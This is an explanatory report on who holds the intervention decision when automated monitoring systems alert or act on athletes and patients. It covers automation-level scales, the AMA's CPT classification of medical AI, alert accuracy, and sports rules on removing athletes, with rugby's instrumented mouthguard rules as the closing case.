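# Alert or act: who holds the intervention decision when AI monitors athletes and patients

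## What separates a system that alerts from a system that acts?

Sports teams and hospitals use health monitoring systems to measure things such as temperature, heart rhythm or blood sugar and compare the results with a normal or safe range. Some systems only send an alert when a measured or predicted value crosses a set limit, and a coach, nurse or doctor then chooses what to do. Others act without waiting for a person to decide, such as an implanted defibrillator that gives a shock when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm. Some arrangements are harder to classify, such as the use of mouthguards with motion sensors in elite rugby. The mouthguard sends an alert after a hard blow to the head, and the rules can then require the player to leave the field for a check.

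Systems that alert and systems that act differ in who holds the intervention decision, the choice to do something to or for a person now. A decision-support system informs or advises a person, who then makes that choice. An autonomous system decides on or carries out the intervention without a person approving it in that case. The difference matters for safety because people and machines make different mistakes, and for accountability because it is hard to blame a doctor for a decision the doctor had no chance to make. Whether a product contains AI is a poor guide to which kind it is. Many products combine machine learning (software that derives its rules from patterns in past data) with fixed limits set by a committee or manufacturer, and either part can be used in a system that alerts or one that acts.

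### One runner, five steps

Before a summer road race, a hypothetical runner swallows a capsule thermometer that transmits her core temperature and puts on a light vest that can pump chilled water across her back. At kilometre 14 her temperature is 39.6 °C and rising. A race doctor is in a tent one kilometre ahead. Five things have to happen before she gets any help.

The first step is to measure her temperature, which the capsule does, though a medic with a thermometer could do it too. The second is to detect that something is out of the ordinary. A computer compares each reading with a threshold, say 40.0 °C, while a medic might see her stagger. The third is to interpret the reading. A temperature of 40.1 °C may reflect nothing worse than hard effort if she is chatting to her neighbour, but if she no longer knows where she is, it probably means heat stroke, which can kill. A doctor interprets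 the reading by talking to her, and a machine-learning model might combine temperature, heart rate and pace into an estimated risk of collapse. The fourth step is to decide whether to let her run on, slow her down, or stop her and cool her. The last is to carry out that decision, as when a marshal takes her by the arm or the pump starts.

Any of the five steps can be assigned to a person or a machine, and automating one does not require automating the next. If the capsule measures, a model interprets, the doctor decides and the pump does the cooling, the system is still decision support, even though machines do nearly everything. If the race rules require every runner above 40.0 °C to stop, the doctor no longer makes that decision, even though a human marshal stops the runner. Who makes the decision, the fourth step, therefore matters more than how many steps are automated.

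The system in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) interprets health data but leaves the decision to the clinician. In the study, 16 health professionals examined a year of synthetic data on activity, sleep and blood pressure for people at risk of heart disease. A large language model summarized trends and anomalies and compared them with World Health Organization recommendations. The professionals could also ask about the data through a chat interface, in which the researchers had deliberately disabled clinical recommendations and exercise prescriptions. The summaries still anchored how the professionals explored the data, and some of them worried about relying on the software too much. With 16 participants and no real patients, the study cannot show whether anybody's treatment would have changed, but it makes it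 plausible that whoever interprets the data has already narrowed the decision.

### Types and levels of automation

The standard way to describe such divisions of labour comes from research on pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists four types of function that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. The runner's five steps follow the same sequence but split analysis into detection and interpretation. The split is useful in health monitoring because detection often relies on a fixed threshold, while interpretation is left to a doctor or a learned model.

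Each type can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the selection of decisions and actions the authors used a ten-point scale, which goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. Applied to the runner, it looks like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the doctor works out what to do and does it |
| 2 | Lists every option: run on, slow down, stop, cool |
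| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one, such as cooling |
| 5 | Starts the pump if the doctor approves |
| 6 | Gives the doctor a limited time to veto, then starts the pump |
| 7 | Starts the pump, then always informs the doctor |
| 8 | Starts the pump and informs the doctor only on request |
| 9 | Starts the pump and informs the doctor only if its program selects the event for reporting |
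| 10 | Chooses and acts with no part for the doctor at all |

The scale is good for describing designs but less reliable for predicting what people will do with them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human operators, agree with an earlier critic that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A level 5 design gives the doctor a choice, but we would have to observe her to learn whether she uses it with forty runners on her screen.

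### Approving, vetoing and supervising

The important boundaries on the scale are around levels 5, 6 and 7. At level 5 a person must approve each action. The doctor's tablet shows a request to start cooling, and the pump stays off until she taps yes. At level 6 she can veto the action. The tablet shows a thirty-second countdown, and the pump starts when it ends unless she cancels. From level 7 up she can at most supervise. The pump starts when the reading reaches 40.0 °C, and she watches a screen and can switch it off.

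Approval and veto can look almost identical, with the same alert on the same tablet, but they lead to different results when the doctor is busy with someone else and doesn't respond. A system that needs her approval waits, which can leave a sick runner uncooled, while a system that gives her a veto goes ahead and may cool a healthy runner. Supervision adds another problem, because some of the action has already happened by the time she reacts. That is tolerable with cold water, which she can turn off, but much less so with an irreversible treatment.

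Writers on AI governance use other terms for much the same distinction. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes a human in the loop, who takes an active part in the system's decisions and can correct them as they happen, and a human on the loop, who monitors a system that operates independently and steps in when something looks wrong. A third term, human in command, refers to a person with ultimate authority over the system, even where it operates by itself. The paper proposes a human in the loop for medium and high risks and a human on the loop for low ones.

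That seems sensible for office work, but it fits the runner badly, since heat stroke is both the gravest risk she faces and the one where waiting for a doctor does the most harm. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review causes delay, which may hinder care in a medical emergency. They also warn that people's ability to override a system may be limited in practice.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, uses a different classification, based on time. Under direct control, the AI performs a task and then waits for its user. Under supervisory control, it senses, decides and acts while a person watches and can intervene. Under no control, the person cannot intervene in time. A cancel button that appears two seconds before the pump starts would therefore count as no control, even if the manual says the user can intervene. The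 chapter also allows for hybrid devices, in which a person controls some functions but not others.

### The AMA's three classes

The American Medical Association (AMA) has the most developed vocabulary for this distinction in American medicine. It maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes U.S. doctors use to report their services to insurers. Since 2022, a CPT appendix has classified medical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. The panel in charge of the codes revised these definitions in May 2026. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel has accepted 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021.

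The current *CPT Appendix S*, published by the AMA, classifies software as assistive when it provides clinically relevant data without deriving a new parameter, an interpretation or a conclusion. A chart of the runner's temperature with the steep stretch highlighted would probably qualify. Software is augmentative when it derives a parameter "qualitatively different than the input", which rules out simple averages and sums. A heat-illness score from 0 to 100, calculated from temperature, heart rate and pace, would fit. The developer should show that such a score is equivalent to a measure already in clinical use or, if the score is new, validate its effect on how doctors manage patients.

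Autonomous software derives parameters and interprets them without a doctor taking part at the time. The AMA divides this class into three levels, which correspond closely to approval, veto and supervision. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or an intervention, which a clinician must implement or reject. At Level II, the clinician must have a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it begins. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a clinician intervenes. Clinicians must still review the software's performance, typically over many interventions. The AMA's scheme has no equivalent to level 10 of the older scale, since a clinician can step in even at Level III.

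At Level II in the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), the software "initiates" diagnosis or management options with an alert or an opportunity for override. This wording didn't specify whether the doctor could override before or after treatment started. The 2026 text places the opportunity before treatment, which makes Level II a veto in the strict sense.

The AMA and the RAPS chapter use "autonomous" differently. The AMA applies it even to Level I software, which is not allowed to act on a patient until a doctor agrees and is therefore decision support in the terms set out at the start. Its 2025 example of the autonomous class was software for retinal imaging, which can produce a diagnosis but does not treat the patient. The RAPS chapter uses the word for devices that a person cannot stop in time.

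### Why "decision support" does not settle who decides

The AMA classifies software by its output and the role of that output in care, to help people write accurate billing codes. The classes therefore only partly settle who makes the decision. *CPT code set facilitates development of useful AI-powered devices* gives, as an example of assistive AI, rules-based algorithms that help doctors choose a patient's best cancer treatment. Assistive is the most modest class, yet it includes software that informs one of the weightiest choices in medicine. At the other end are autonomous devices, which Richard Frank, who co-chaired the working group behind the taxonomy, insists remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician" in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*.

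Suppose the organisers of two races buy the same software, which sends an alert at 40.0 °C, and both call it decision support. In one race, the doctor reads the alert and does what she thinks best. In the other, the rules require any runner with an alert to stop. The software and its AMA class are the same in both races, but in the second, nobody at the roadside decides whether a runner stops. Identifying who does decide requires four facts that are not on any product label.

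The most obvious difference is whether the response is mandatory. A mandatory trigger is an alert that the rules require people to answer with one fixed action. The people who wrote the rules made the intervention decision in advance, for every runner, without seeing any of them.

Somebody also chose the threshold. The system would stop far more runners at 39.5 °C than at 40.5 °C, so whoever chose it has a part in every later decision. The manufacturer, the race committee or the doctor may have set it, and they want different things. Someone still has to choose a threshold when the system uses machine learning. A model may estimate a runner's risk of collapse at 31 per cent, but the alert goes out because a person set the threshold at 30 per cent.

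A person may also have the power to override the system, which means to cancel what it advises or does, or to act against it. This power often works in only one direction. The rules might let the doctor stop a runner whose reading is normal but forbid her to let a runner with a high reading continue, even if she thinks the runner is fit to do so. The runner may or may not have the right to refuse.

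Finally, the default action is what happens if nobody responds in time. It is easy to overlook because designers tend to describe the system with an attentive doctor watching it. When an alert goes unanswered for a minute, a system that lets the runner carry on needs a person to make every rescue, while one that starts the pump needs a person to correct any mistake. Where doctors are scarce and alerts frequent, the default may determine what happens in more cases than the doctor does.

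### How often the alert is right

All of these arrangements depend on an alert that is sometimes wrong, and three measures describe its errors. Suppose 1,000 runners start on a hot day, 20 of them develop heat illness that needs treatment, and the system raises an alert for 67.

| | Heat illness | No heat illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

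Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 18 of 67, or 27 per cent. Almost three in four alerts are wrong despite the high sensitivity and specificity, because healthy runners outnumber ill ones by 49 to 1 and an error rate of 5 per cent among them produces 49 false alarms.

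Positive predictive value therefore depends on the setting as well as the device. On a cool day when only 2 runners in 1,000 fall ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a value of about 3.5 per cent. The organisers could raise the threshold to cut false alarms, but they would miss more ill runners. If the higher threshold produced 10 false alerts instead of 49 on the hot day but caught only 14 of the 20 ill runners, the positive predictive value would rise to 58 per cent, and six ill runners would go unflagged instead of two.

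The better threshold depends on what happens after an alert. If the alert only prompts the doctor to check, 49 false alarms mean 49 unnecessary checks. If it starts the pump, 49 healthy people have their backs cooled. If it makes withdrawal mandatory, 49 people who were fit to continue must leave the race.

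## Who has the authority to stop an athlete?

Sports had to settle who could stop an athlete long before anyone wore a sensor, so the people who receive an alert from a monitoring system already have rules about this. The team's doctor, a doctor independent of both teams, an athletic trainer, the referee, the coach and the athlete may all have a say. They answer to different employers, and some have more to lose than others by stopping an athlete.

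A team doctor examines and treats players and usually decides whether an injured one may return, but works for a club or university that also wants to win. Athletic trainers, in the American sense, are healthcare professionals who treat injuries under a physician's direction, and they often have the same employer as the coach. The league typically appoints an independent doctor, who has no tie to either team. The referee works for the competition and can halt play, though few referees can diagnose an injury. A coach chooses who plays and can take anyone off, so the rules focus on preventing coaches from sending an injured player back. Athletes can always choose to stop, but many want to continue.

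### Three rule books

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most large college sports programmes in the United States, gives the decision to each school's medical staff. Its Division I bylaw on independent medical care, in the version effective since August 2024, requires schools to affirm the "unchallengeable autonomous authority" of team physicians and athletic trainers over medical management and return to play. "Autonomous" here means independent of the coach, not automated. The team physician has final authority among the medical staff, according to the NCAA's *Independent Medical Care for College Student-Athletes Guidelines*. A coach cannot override a physician or trainer who holds an athlete out for medical reasons, as the National Athletic Trainers' Association stressed in its *Official Statement in Support of New NCAA Autonomous 5 (aka Power 5)* rules.

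The bylaw does less to separate medical staff from people who might pressure them. The guidelines let the staff report to the athletics department, student health services, a medical school or a private practice. The NCAA's *Independent Medical Care Legislation* (2017), a briefing for schools, sets out only one explicit condition, that no coach may be a clinician's sole supervisor or have sole power to hire, retain and dismiss one. A coach who shares that power with an administrator would seem to satisfy the wording, even though the briefing says coaches should be "completely de-coupled" from medical decisions.

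The National Football League (NFL) leaves most decisions with a doctor from the player's own club but adds outsiders who watch for injuries. Under the concussion protocol as amended in October 2022 (NFL, 2022), three unaffiliated neurotrauma consultants attend each game. They are physicians with experience of acute head injuries and no tie to any club. One stands on each sideline, and the third watches video from a booth in the stadium. The NFL also retains two athletic trainers, unaffiliated with any team, who work in the booth as spotters. The NFL lists a newer edition of the protocol, dated September 2024, and Sports Illustrated's *How Does Concussion Protocol Work* described the same roles in November 2025.

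When a spotter sees a player stumble after a blow to the head, the spotter radios the club doctor and the sideline consultant, notes the time, and waits for the club's staff to confirm that they have examined him. If the player heads back onto the field before they confirm, the spotter must call a medical time-out. An official then stops the game and stays with the player until the club's medical staff arrive and take him off. He normally misses at least one play. This is a mandatory trigger, with a person instead of a sensor setting it off. It obliges the club to examine the player, but the spotter has no say in the result.

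The diagnosis and the decision to send a player back belong "exclusively" to the club doctor. A consultant who disagrees can explain why in private, and the club doctor then decides. The exception is when a member of the club's medical team or a neutral sideline observer sees a "no-go" sign: loss of consciousness, confusion, amnesia or ataxia (neurological problems with balance, coordination or speech). The protocol then treats the player as concussed, and he cannot return that day.

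The NFL's rule on ataxia has taken some of the decision away from the club doctor. Under the 2018 changes in the league's *Concussion Protocol & Return-to-Participation Protocol*, an unsteady player had to stay out if the team physician, after consulting the neutral physician, attributed the unsteadiness to a neurological cause. Since October 2022, a diagnosis of ataxia by any club or neutral physician has been enough to keep the player out (Healio, 2022).

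Independent doctors have more power once the game is over. A concussed player works through five phases of exercise and practice under his club's supervision. After the club doctor clears him, an independent neurological consultant must examine him and confirm that the concussion has resolved. The NFL (2020) already required this in July 2020. An independent doctor can therefore block a return days later, but can only argue against one on the day of the injury unless there is a no-go sign.

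In boxing, the referee can end a bout even if the boxer and the corner both want to continue. The corner can also withdraw its boxer. A ringside doctor examines injuries, but whether the doctor can stop the bout directly or only advise the referee depends on the sanctioning body. The referee has no stake in who wins and stands close enough to step in within a second or two, which is important when the next punch may do the damage. But the referee is usually not a doctor and has to judge a possible brain injury by eye.

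| | Who can start an assessment | Who can end participation | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCAA | Team physician or athletic trainer | Team physician or athletic trainer | No coach or administrator; the team physician has final medical authority |
| NFL (concussion) | The player, by reporting symptoms; teammates, coaches, officials, club medical staff, spotters, neutral consultants | Club doctor; also any club medic or neutral observer who sees a no-go sign | Nobody can reverse a no-go finding that day; a later return needs an independent consultant's agreement |
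| Boxing | Referee, who can call in the ringside doctor | Referee or the boxer's corner; in some jurisdictions the doctor | Nobody during the bout |

In all three, more people can take an athlete out than can put one back. That makes sense if playing on with an injury is worse than needlessly missing part of a contest, but it also puts most of the pressure on the person who decides when the athlete returns.

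### Pressure to send players back

*Pressure on Sports Medicine Clinicians to Prematurely Return Collegiate Athletes to Play After Concussion* (Kroshus, Baugh and colleagues, 2015) reports a web survey of 789 athletic trainers and 111 team physicians at 530 NCAA schools. Of these 900 clinicians, 64.4 per cent had felt pressure from athletes to clear them too early after a concussion, 53.7 per cent had felt such pressure from coaches, and 6.6 per cent from other clinicians. Clinicians reported more pressure from coaches when their department came under athletics rather than a medical institution, and women reported more of it than men.

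The survey shows that pressure was common, but Becker's Spine Review's *Pressure to clear concussed athletes* notes that the study did not measure how often the pressure occurred or how strong it was, or establish whether it changed any decision to return a player. A one-time survey also cannot show that moving a department out of athletics would reduce the pressure, because schools that have done so may differ in other ways.

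Two smaller surveys had similar results. Education Week (2013) reported on a *Chronicle of Higher Education* poll of 101 head trainers and other medical staff at top college football programmes. Fifty-three had felt pressure from football coaches to return a player faster than was medically best for him, and 42 had felt it after a concussion. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Conflicts of Interest* (2015), a co-author describes a survey of 328 athletes on 19 contact or collision teams at four colleges. About a quarter reported pressure to play on after a head impact, with teammates, parents and fans among the possible sources as well as coaches. The sample left out football and hockey, so it provides little evidence about two of the sports where head impacts are a major concern.

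All three surveys predate the NCAA's rule, which took effect for the largest conferences in August 2016. A later survey by the National Athletic Trainers' Association suggests that the rule did not settle the matter. According to Athletic Business' *Only Half of Collegiate-Level Sports Programs Follow Medical Model of Care*, 76.26 per cent of the trainers who responded felt they had medical autonomy, but only 51.73 per cent of programmes followed the model the NCAA had legislated. Athletic Business' *Survey Medical Staff Pressured on Student Athlete Health* reports that, in the same survey, 36.32 per cent said a coach could influence the hiring or firing of medical staff, and 18.73 per cent reported a coach playing an athlete whom medical staff had ruled ineligible. These are trainers' own accounts, not audited cases, but if even a fraction are accurate, some coaches were overruling medical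 staff whose authority is unchallengeable under the rules.

Professional leagues can punish interference more heavily. In October 2025 Brian Daboll, then head coach of the New York Giants, entered the medical tent during a concussion check on his quarterback, Jaxson Dart. He said he wanted to know how long the check would take because he had a fourth-down decision to make. The league fined the club $200,000, Daboll $100,000 and a player who had gone in with him $15,000 (Hackney, 2025, *NFL-NFLPA Investigate, Find Giants and Other Relevant Parties 'Properly Followed' Concussion Protocols*). The league and the players' union agreed that the intrusion had not affected the examination. The league then reminded every team that it can lose draft picks for interfering for competitive reasons (NBC Sports, *After Jaxson Dart incident, NFL sends all teams a concussion protocol reminder*).

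### Independent doctors and team doctors

The surveys support using independent doctors. A coach has less to threaten a doctor with if he has no influence over her job, and she has less reason to please a player she won't see again next week. Even when doctors are independent of the club, the league has its own interest in star players taking the field. To address this, the NFL requires both its chief medical officer and the union's medical director to approve the neurotrauma consultants.

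Team doctors have the advantage of knowing the athlete. A neutral consultant who met a linebacker an hour before kick-off cannot tell that he is unusually quiet. The consultant can compare the player's concussion test scores with his baseline from before the season, but the NFL protocol warns that a concussed player can match or beat his baseline. The protocol therefore stresses "knowing the athlete" and the subtle changes in personality that an injury can cause.

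These arguments apply to different parts of the decision. An independent doctor can insist that a player be examined without knowing him well, but noticing that he is not himself takes familiarity. It would follow that either doctor should be able to keep a player out, and that both should have to agree before he returns. The NFL requires both doctors to agree before a player returns from a diagnosed concussion, but on game day the club doctor can still send a player back over the consultant's objection. Requiring agreement on game day as well would keep out more healthy players, and the league may be unwilling to accept that.

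Outside head, neck and spinal injuries, these consultants have no comparable role, so the decision depends much more on the club and the doctors it consults, as a recent dispute shows. In October 2026 the Philadelphia Eagles cleared quarterback Jalen Hurts to play in London with a blood clot. The team said tests had shown that the clot was superficial and the medical consensus was that he could play safely. He and the team later disclosed a deep vein thrombosis and clots in both lungs. Field Level Media's *NFL commissioner defends Eagles, treatment of Jalen Hurts* (2026) reports that the league's chief medical officer retraced the steps and called the approach "appropriately guarded", but the players' union demanded a full investigation, which the commissioner said he welcomed. The bad outcome does not prove that the clearance was wrong given what the doctors knew, but an independent doctor's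 agreement before the game might have reduced the dispute.

### Who receives the alert

A sensor can change who knows about a problem first, but it does not change any of these rules. For example, a college softball pitcher might wear a device that estimates the stress on her throwing arm and sends an alert when that stress gets too high. *No Pain, No Privacy*, by Curd and Buchanan (2026), mentions such workload monitors, which may flag arm stress before a coach or trainer can see any sign of it.

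If only the pitcher gets the alert, she can stop, or she can keep it to herself to finish the inning. If it goes to her coach, the coach can rest her without consulting anyone, since choosing the team is the coach's job. But the coach can also ignore it, and the NCAA's rule would not help then, because medical staff cannot use their authority over a problem they don't know about. Sending the alert to the athletic trainer gives it to someone with both the authority and the training to act on it.

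The device can also strengthen or weaken the trainer's position. An alert gives her evidence to show a coach who wants the pitcher back, and it leaves a record that may matter if someone asks who is liable. But if she thinks the pitcher looks hurt and the reading is normal, the coach can use the reading to argue against her. A trainer who had full authority before the device was introduced now has to justify a judgment that contradicts the reading, even though the rules haven't changed.

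An alert that also goes to someone outside the team is harder for the team to suppress. In the NFL, for example, spotters radio the club doctor and the neutral consultant at the same time, the club must confirm that it has acted, and the spotters report to league and union doctors after the game. A sensor alert could follow the same route. In elite rugby, a matchday doctor independent of both teams fills part of this outside role.

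A mandatory trigger goes further, because nobody on the sideline can be persuaded to ignore it. This protects a trainer whose job the coach can influence, but also prevents her from using what she knows about the player to overrule a wrong alert.

The NCAA's *Performance Technologies Recommendations*, published in March 2026, advise schools to specify in writing who may access, interpret and communicate athletes' monitoring data. If the data might inform medical decisions, sports medicine staff should be involved and should keep their authority over return to play. These are recommendations, so a school that goes against them by sending every alert straight to the coach might not be breaking a rule.

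### Consent, refusal and access to the data

Athletes can usually refuse an examination, but they then have to stop playing. The NFL's labour agreement, as reproduced in Over the Cap's *NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement*, bars a player who does not take part in the concussion evaluation from returning to that game. Removal is therefore the default, and the player must cooperate to return. Some players resent how often they are checked. Sports Illustrated's *The NFL Should Be Treating More Players Like Jaxson Dart*, an opinion piece from August 2026, describes Dart's frustration at repeated trips to the medical tent but argues that the league should check other quarterbacks just as readily.

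Athletes may hide symptoms if seeking help means being removed from competition. In June 2025, an NCAA committee argued that athletes should be able to seek care for a potentially catastrophic condition during competition without risking exclusion from the rest of it (NCAA, 2025). Similarly, if every sensor alert means removal, athletes have a reason not to wear the sensor.

Consent to wearing the device is a separate question, and in college sport it may not be freely given. Curd, a former Duke pitcher, and Buchanan argue that athletes have already committed to a school when they see the consent form, and that changing schools is unrealistic for many. They add that the coach's power makes it hard to refuse even when tracking is optional. They cite an October 2025 NCAA survey of nearly 6,800 Division I athletes in which more than 60 per cent reported using performance technology. Of those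 users, 48 per cent also used it outside athletic activity. The response rate was about 12 per cent, so the true figures may be higher or lower.

An athlete may also agree to one use of her data and have it used for another. Curd and Buchanan want consent to be specific and revocable, so that agreeing to a recovery tracker would not let a school use the data for discipline or roster selection. By the same logic, her consent should not let the school use the tracker to pull her out of a match. They would give trainers and physicians the detailed health data they need but keep raw sleep and body-composition records from coaches. They accept that tracking may have to be compulsory where it is medically necessary or required for safety, and most systems that can stop an athlete would fall under that exception.

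The law does not give athletes a consistent right to see or control their data. The same heart-rate record may be covered by health-privacy law, education-records law or little more than a company's privacy policy, depending on who holds it. Players in several unionized leagues, including the NFL and the women's basketball league, have negotiated protections that often include some mix of consent, confidentiality, deletion rights and limits on using the data in contract talks. College athletes have no union to negotiate for them. There is also little research on where their data goes. Childs, Brewer and colleagues interviewed 15 college athletes to map how data from continuous wearables is shared, and present the work as a first step.

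A more ambitious proposal is to involve athletes before the system is built. *Games Wide Open to athlete partnership in building artificial intelligence systems* (Mekki, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) calls for athletes, clinicians and patients to take part at every stage of development, from conception to evaluation, and for developers to share all data openly with end users. It also calls for models that fit the individual athlete and adapt as the athlete changes. According to the paper, systems built this way would be more accurate, easier to use and more widely trusted. That is plausible, since athletes know when a device chafes or gives readings that make no sense, but the article is a short commentary and tests none of these claims.

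The proposal also conflicts with the college rules on the coach's role. Mekki and colleagues favour shared decision-making, in which the athlete, the clinicians and others such as coaches or managers deliberate together about a return to play. The NCAA wants coaches to have no part in that decision. Deliberation with the coach may work when there are weeks to discuss a knee injury and the athlete can speak freely. It looks much riskier on the sideline, given how many clinicians reported pressure from coaches after concussions. For the same reason, the "end users" who receive all the data should not automatically include the coach. Athletes could still help choose the threshold and the response before the season starts, when no game depends on the answer.

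## Who decides when a mouthguard alert takes a rugby player off?

In elite rugby union today, World Rugby, the sport's international governing body, decides in advance when a mouthguard alert takes a player off. It sets a threshold and requires removal whenever an impact exceeds it. The only decision left at the ground is whether the player can come back, and a doctor makes it. For a time from March 2024, a doctor could instead check the player on the field and put off the full assessment until half-time or full-time. Super League, the top competition in European rugby league, adopted union's thresholds in 2026, and its coaches soon asked for more discretion.

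### From tooth to touchline

Each player gets a mouthguard made to fit a scan of their teeth, with a battery and sensors between its layers. The upper teeth move with the skull, so they are a good place to measure head movement. Sensors on clothing or equipment can shift during an impact, and skin slides under a patch, as Haughey, Tierney and colleagues explain in *Beyond protection* (2026).

*Head Kinematics Associated with Off-Field Head Injury Assessment (HIA1) Events* (Allan, Tooby and colleagues, 2024) describes the mouthguard that English club players wore in the 2022/23 season. An accelerometer measures how sharply the head speeds up or slows down in a straight line, and a gyroscope measures how fast it turns. Both take 3,200 readings a second. An infrared sensor checks that the mouthguard is against the teeth. When acceleration along any axis passes 8 g (eight times the acceleration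 of a falling object), the device saves the readings from the 10 milliseconds before that moment and the 40 after it. Its American manufacturer, Prevent Biometrics, chose 8 g to leave out most jolts from running, jumping and changing direction.

Researchers call each of these recordings a head acceleration event. A blow to the head can cause one, but so can a hard tackle to the chest that whips the head back or forward.

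The recording also contains noise, which software has to remove. It first filters out any fluctuation faster than 200 cycles a second. A machine-learning algorithm from Prevent then grades the remaining noise as minimal, moderate or severe (Owen, Roe and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Probability of Head Acceleration Events*). The software filters the noisier signals again, with cut-offs of 100 and 50 cycles a second. In the English data, 91.5 per cent of 47,741 events had minimal noise, 6.8 per cent had moderate noise and 1.7 per cent had severe noise. Finally, the software calculates how the head's centre of gravity moved and takes the peak values.

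This grading is the only step that the researchers describe as machine learning, and it assesses the signal, not the player. It could still affect who leaves the field. If the algorithm mistook a real impact for noise, a heavier filter would flatten the sharp peak, and a reading above the threshold might drop below it. Noise graded as a clean signal could push a reading above the threshold. The algorithm is proprietary, so a doctor who doubts an alert cannot check how it graded the signal.

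Software then compares the impact's peak linear acceleration and peak angular acceleration, which measures how abruptly the head starts or stops turning, with fixed limits. This step uses no machine learning. The linear limit is 75 g for men and 65 g for women, and the angular limit is 4,500 radians per second squared (rad/s²) for men and women alike. An impact has to exceed both limits. Haughey and colleagues write that an accumulation of impacts can also reach the threshold, but rugby league's published limits apply to one impact at a time.

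The mouthguard sends the alert by Bluetooth to a device beside the pitch, and the newest version also flashes red in the player's mouth. The player then goes through the Head Injury Assessment (HIA). In union, the first stage, HIA1, is a 12-minute check away from the field for players who may be concussed. Players with a definite sign of concussion leave the field and do not return to the match. HIA2 follows within two hours of the match and HIA3 after 36 to 48 hours, and both use SCAT6, a standard set of tests.

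The mouthguard measures how violently the head moved but does not diagnose concussion. A doctor has to work out how the movement affected the player.

The accuracy figures for instrumented mouthguards describe how well they detect impacts, which is easy to confuse with how well they detect concussion. World Rugby's *Instrumented Mouthguards Specification* requires a positive predictive value of at least 90 per cent and a sensitivity to direct head impacts of at least 80 per cent. For the first figure, a reading counts as correct if the video shows an impact to the player's head or body at that moment, whatever its effect on the brain.

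In the laboratory, at least 80 per cent of readings must be within 20 per cent of the true value. A 75 g impact may therefore register as between 60 and 90 g, and up to one reading in five may fall outside that range. The specification also requires a score of at least 0.90 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The Prevent mouthguard has scored 0.97 to 0.98 for linear acceleration and 0.91 to 0.98 for angular acceleration, but Allan and colleagues caution that it may perform differently in a match.

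The specification requires data only within five minutes of the end of each half, and recommends access within 30 seconds. A mouthguard could therefore meet the minimum but deliver its data too late to take a player off during play. The specification lists only two models, both from Prevent, for matches at the premium level of the HIA.

### How the rule changed

World Rugby has gone from mandatory removal to a doctor's discretion and back again.

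| Period | What follows an alert | Who decides on immediate removal |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2024 | The player leaves for HIA1 | Nobody at the ground; the rule requires it |
| From March 2024 | A doctor checks the player on the field; HIA1 can wait until half-time or full-time | The doctor |
| By August 2025 | The player leaves at the next stoppage | Nobody at the ground; the rule requires it |
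| With the light, from August 2025 | The referee stops play and the player leaves | Nobody at the ground; the rule requires it |

World Rugby announced the alerts in 2023, put an initial €2 million into the technology, and chose WXV, an elite women's competition, for their debut that autumn. The alerts would go to the independent matchday doctor and allow players to come off for an assessment after a heavy impact, even if they had shown no symptoms and the cameras had not captured the impact.

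Players who did not wear the mouthguard lost access to the HIA during matches. A player with a possible concussion can return only through HIA1, so any suspected concussion would presumably end the match for a player without the mouthguard. In the 2024 Six Nations, Scotland's George Turner became the first player to leave the field because of an alert, according to Haughey and colleagues.

Mandatory removal lasted about two months. From the weekend of 8 March 2024, World Rugby replaced it with an interim rule on the advice of its Concussion Working Group. After an alert, a doctor checked the player on the field. If the doctor had any concern, the player left for an HIA. Otherwise the player could play on but still had to take the full HIA1 at half-time or full-time, followed by HIA2 and HIA3. The matchday doctor kept the power to take off any injured player, with or without an alert.

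World Rugby's reason was that weak signals in some stadiums delayed alerts to the pitch-side doctor, though it said the mouthguards themselves were working. By the time a late alert arrives, the player may have been in several more collisions, and the medical staff may not know which one to look for on the video.

The interim rule had its own drawback. A quick check on the field is best at finding obvious signs, but the alerts were meant to catch players without any, so those players were the most likely to pass the check.

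The interim rule was to remain while World Rugby evaluated ways to shorten the signal delay. By August 2025, removal was mandatory again. RugbyPass (2025) reported that the alert reached the touchline within a few seconds, and medical staff waited for a break in play before taking the player off. Faster signals are probably why the requirement returned, since delay was the only fault World Rugby had cited when it relaxed the rule.

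The light arrived the same month at the Women's Rugby World Cup, after a trial in Major League Rugby, the North American professional league. World Rugby planned to extend it to the elite men's game for the new season, with the southern hemisphere's Rugby Championship following in 2026. Lindsay Starling, World Rugby's science and medical manager, told RugbyPass that the light comes on without delay, so players know which collision caused it. She compared the stoppage to one where the referee is the first to notice that a player on the ground is unwell. But that referee has looked at the player and formed an opinion, which a referee doesn't need to do before stopping play for a red light.

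Haughey and colleagues advise interpreting sensor readings in context and checking them against video where possible. When an alert makes removal mandatory, this can happen only after the player has left the field.

In November 2025, in the 34th minute of South Africa's win over Italy, prop Gerhard Steenekamp's mouthguard registered an impact above the threshold. According to TNT Sports' *What are smart mouthguards in rugby union?* (2025), South Africa's medical staff at first tried to keep him on, but the matchday doctor insisted that he go for an HIA. TNT Sports sees this as proof that rugby needs an independent doctor. The incident suggests that even a mandatory trigger needs someone to enforce it, preferably someone with no stake in the result. The South African staff did not necessarily misjudge Steenekamp's condition. He may well have looked fine to them, but the rule required an HIA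 regardless.

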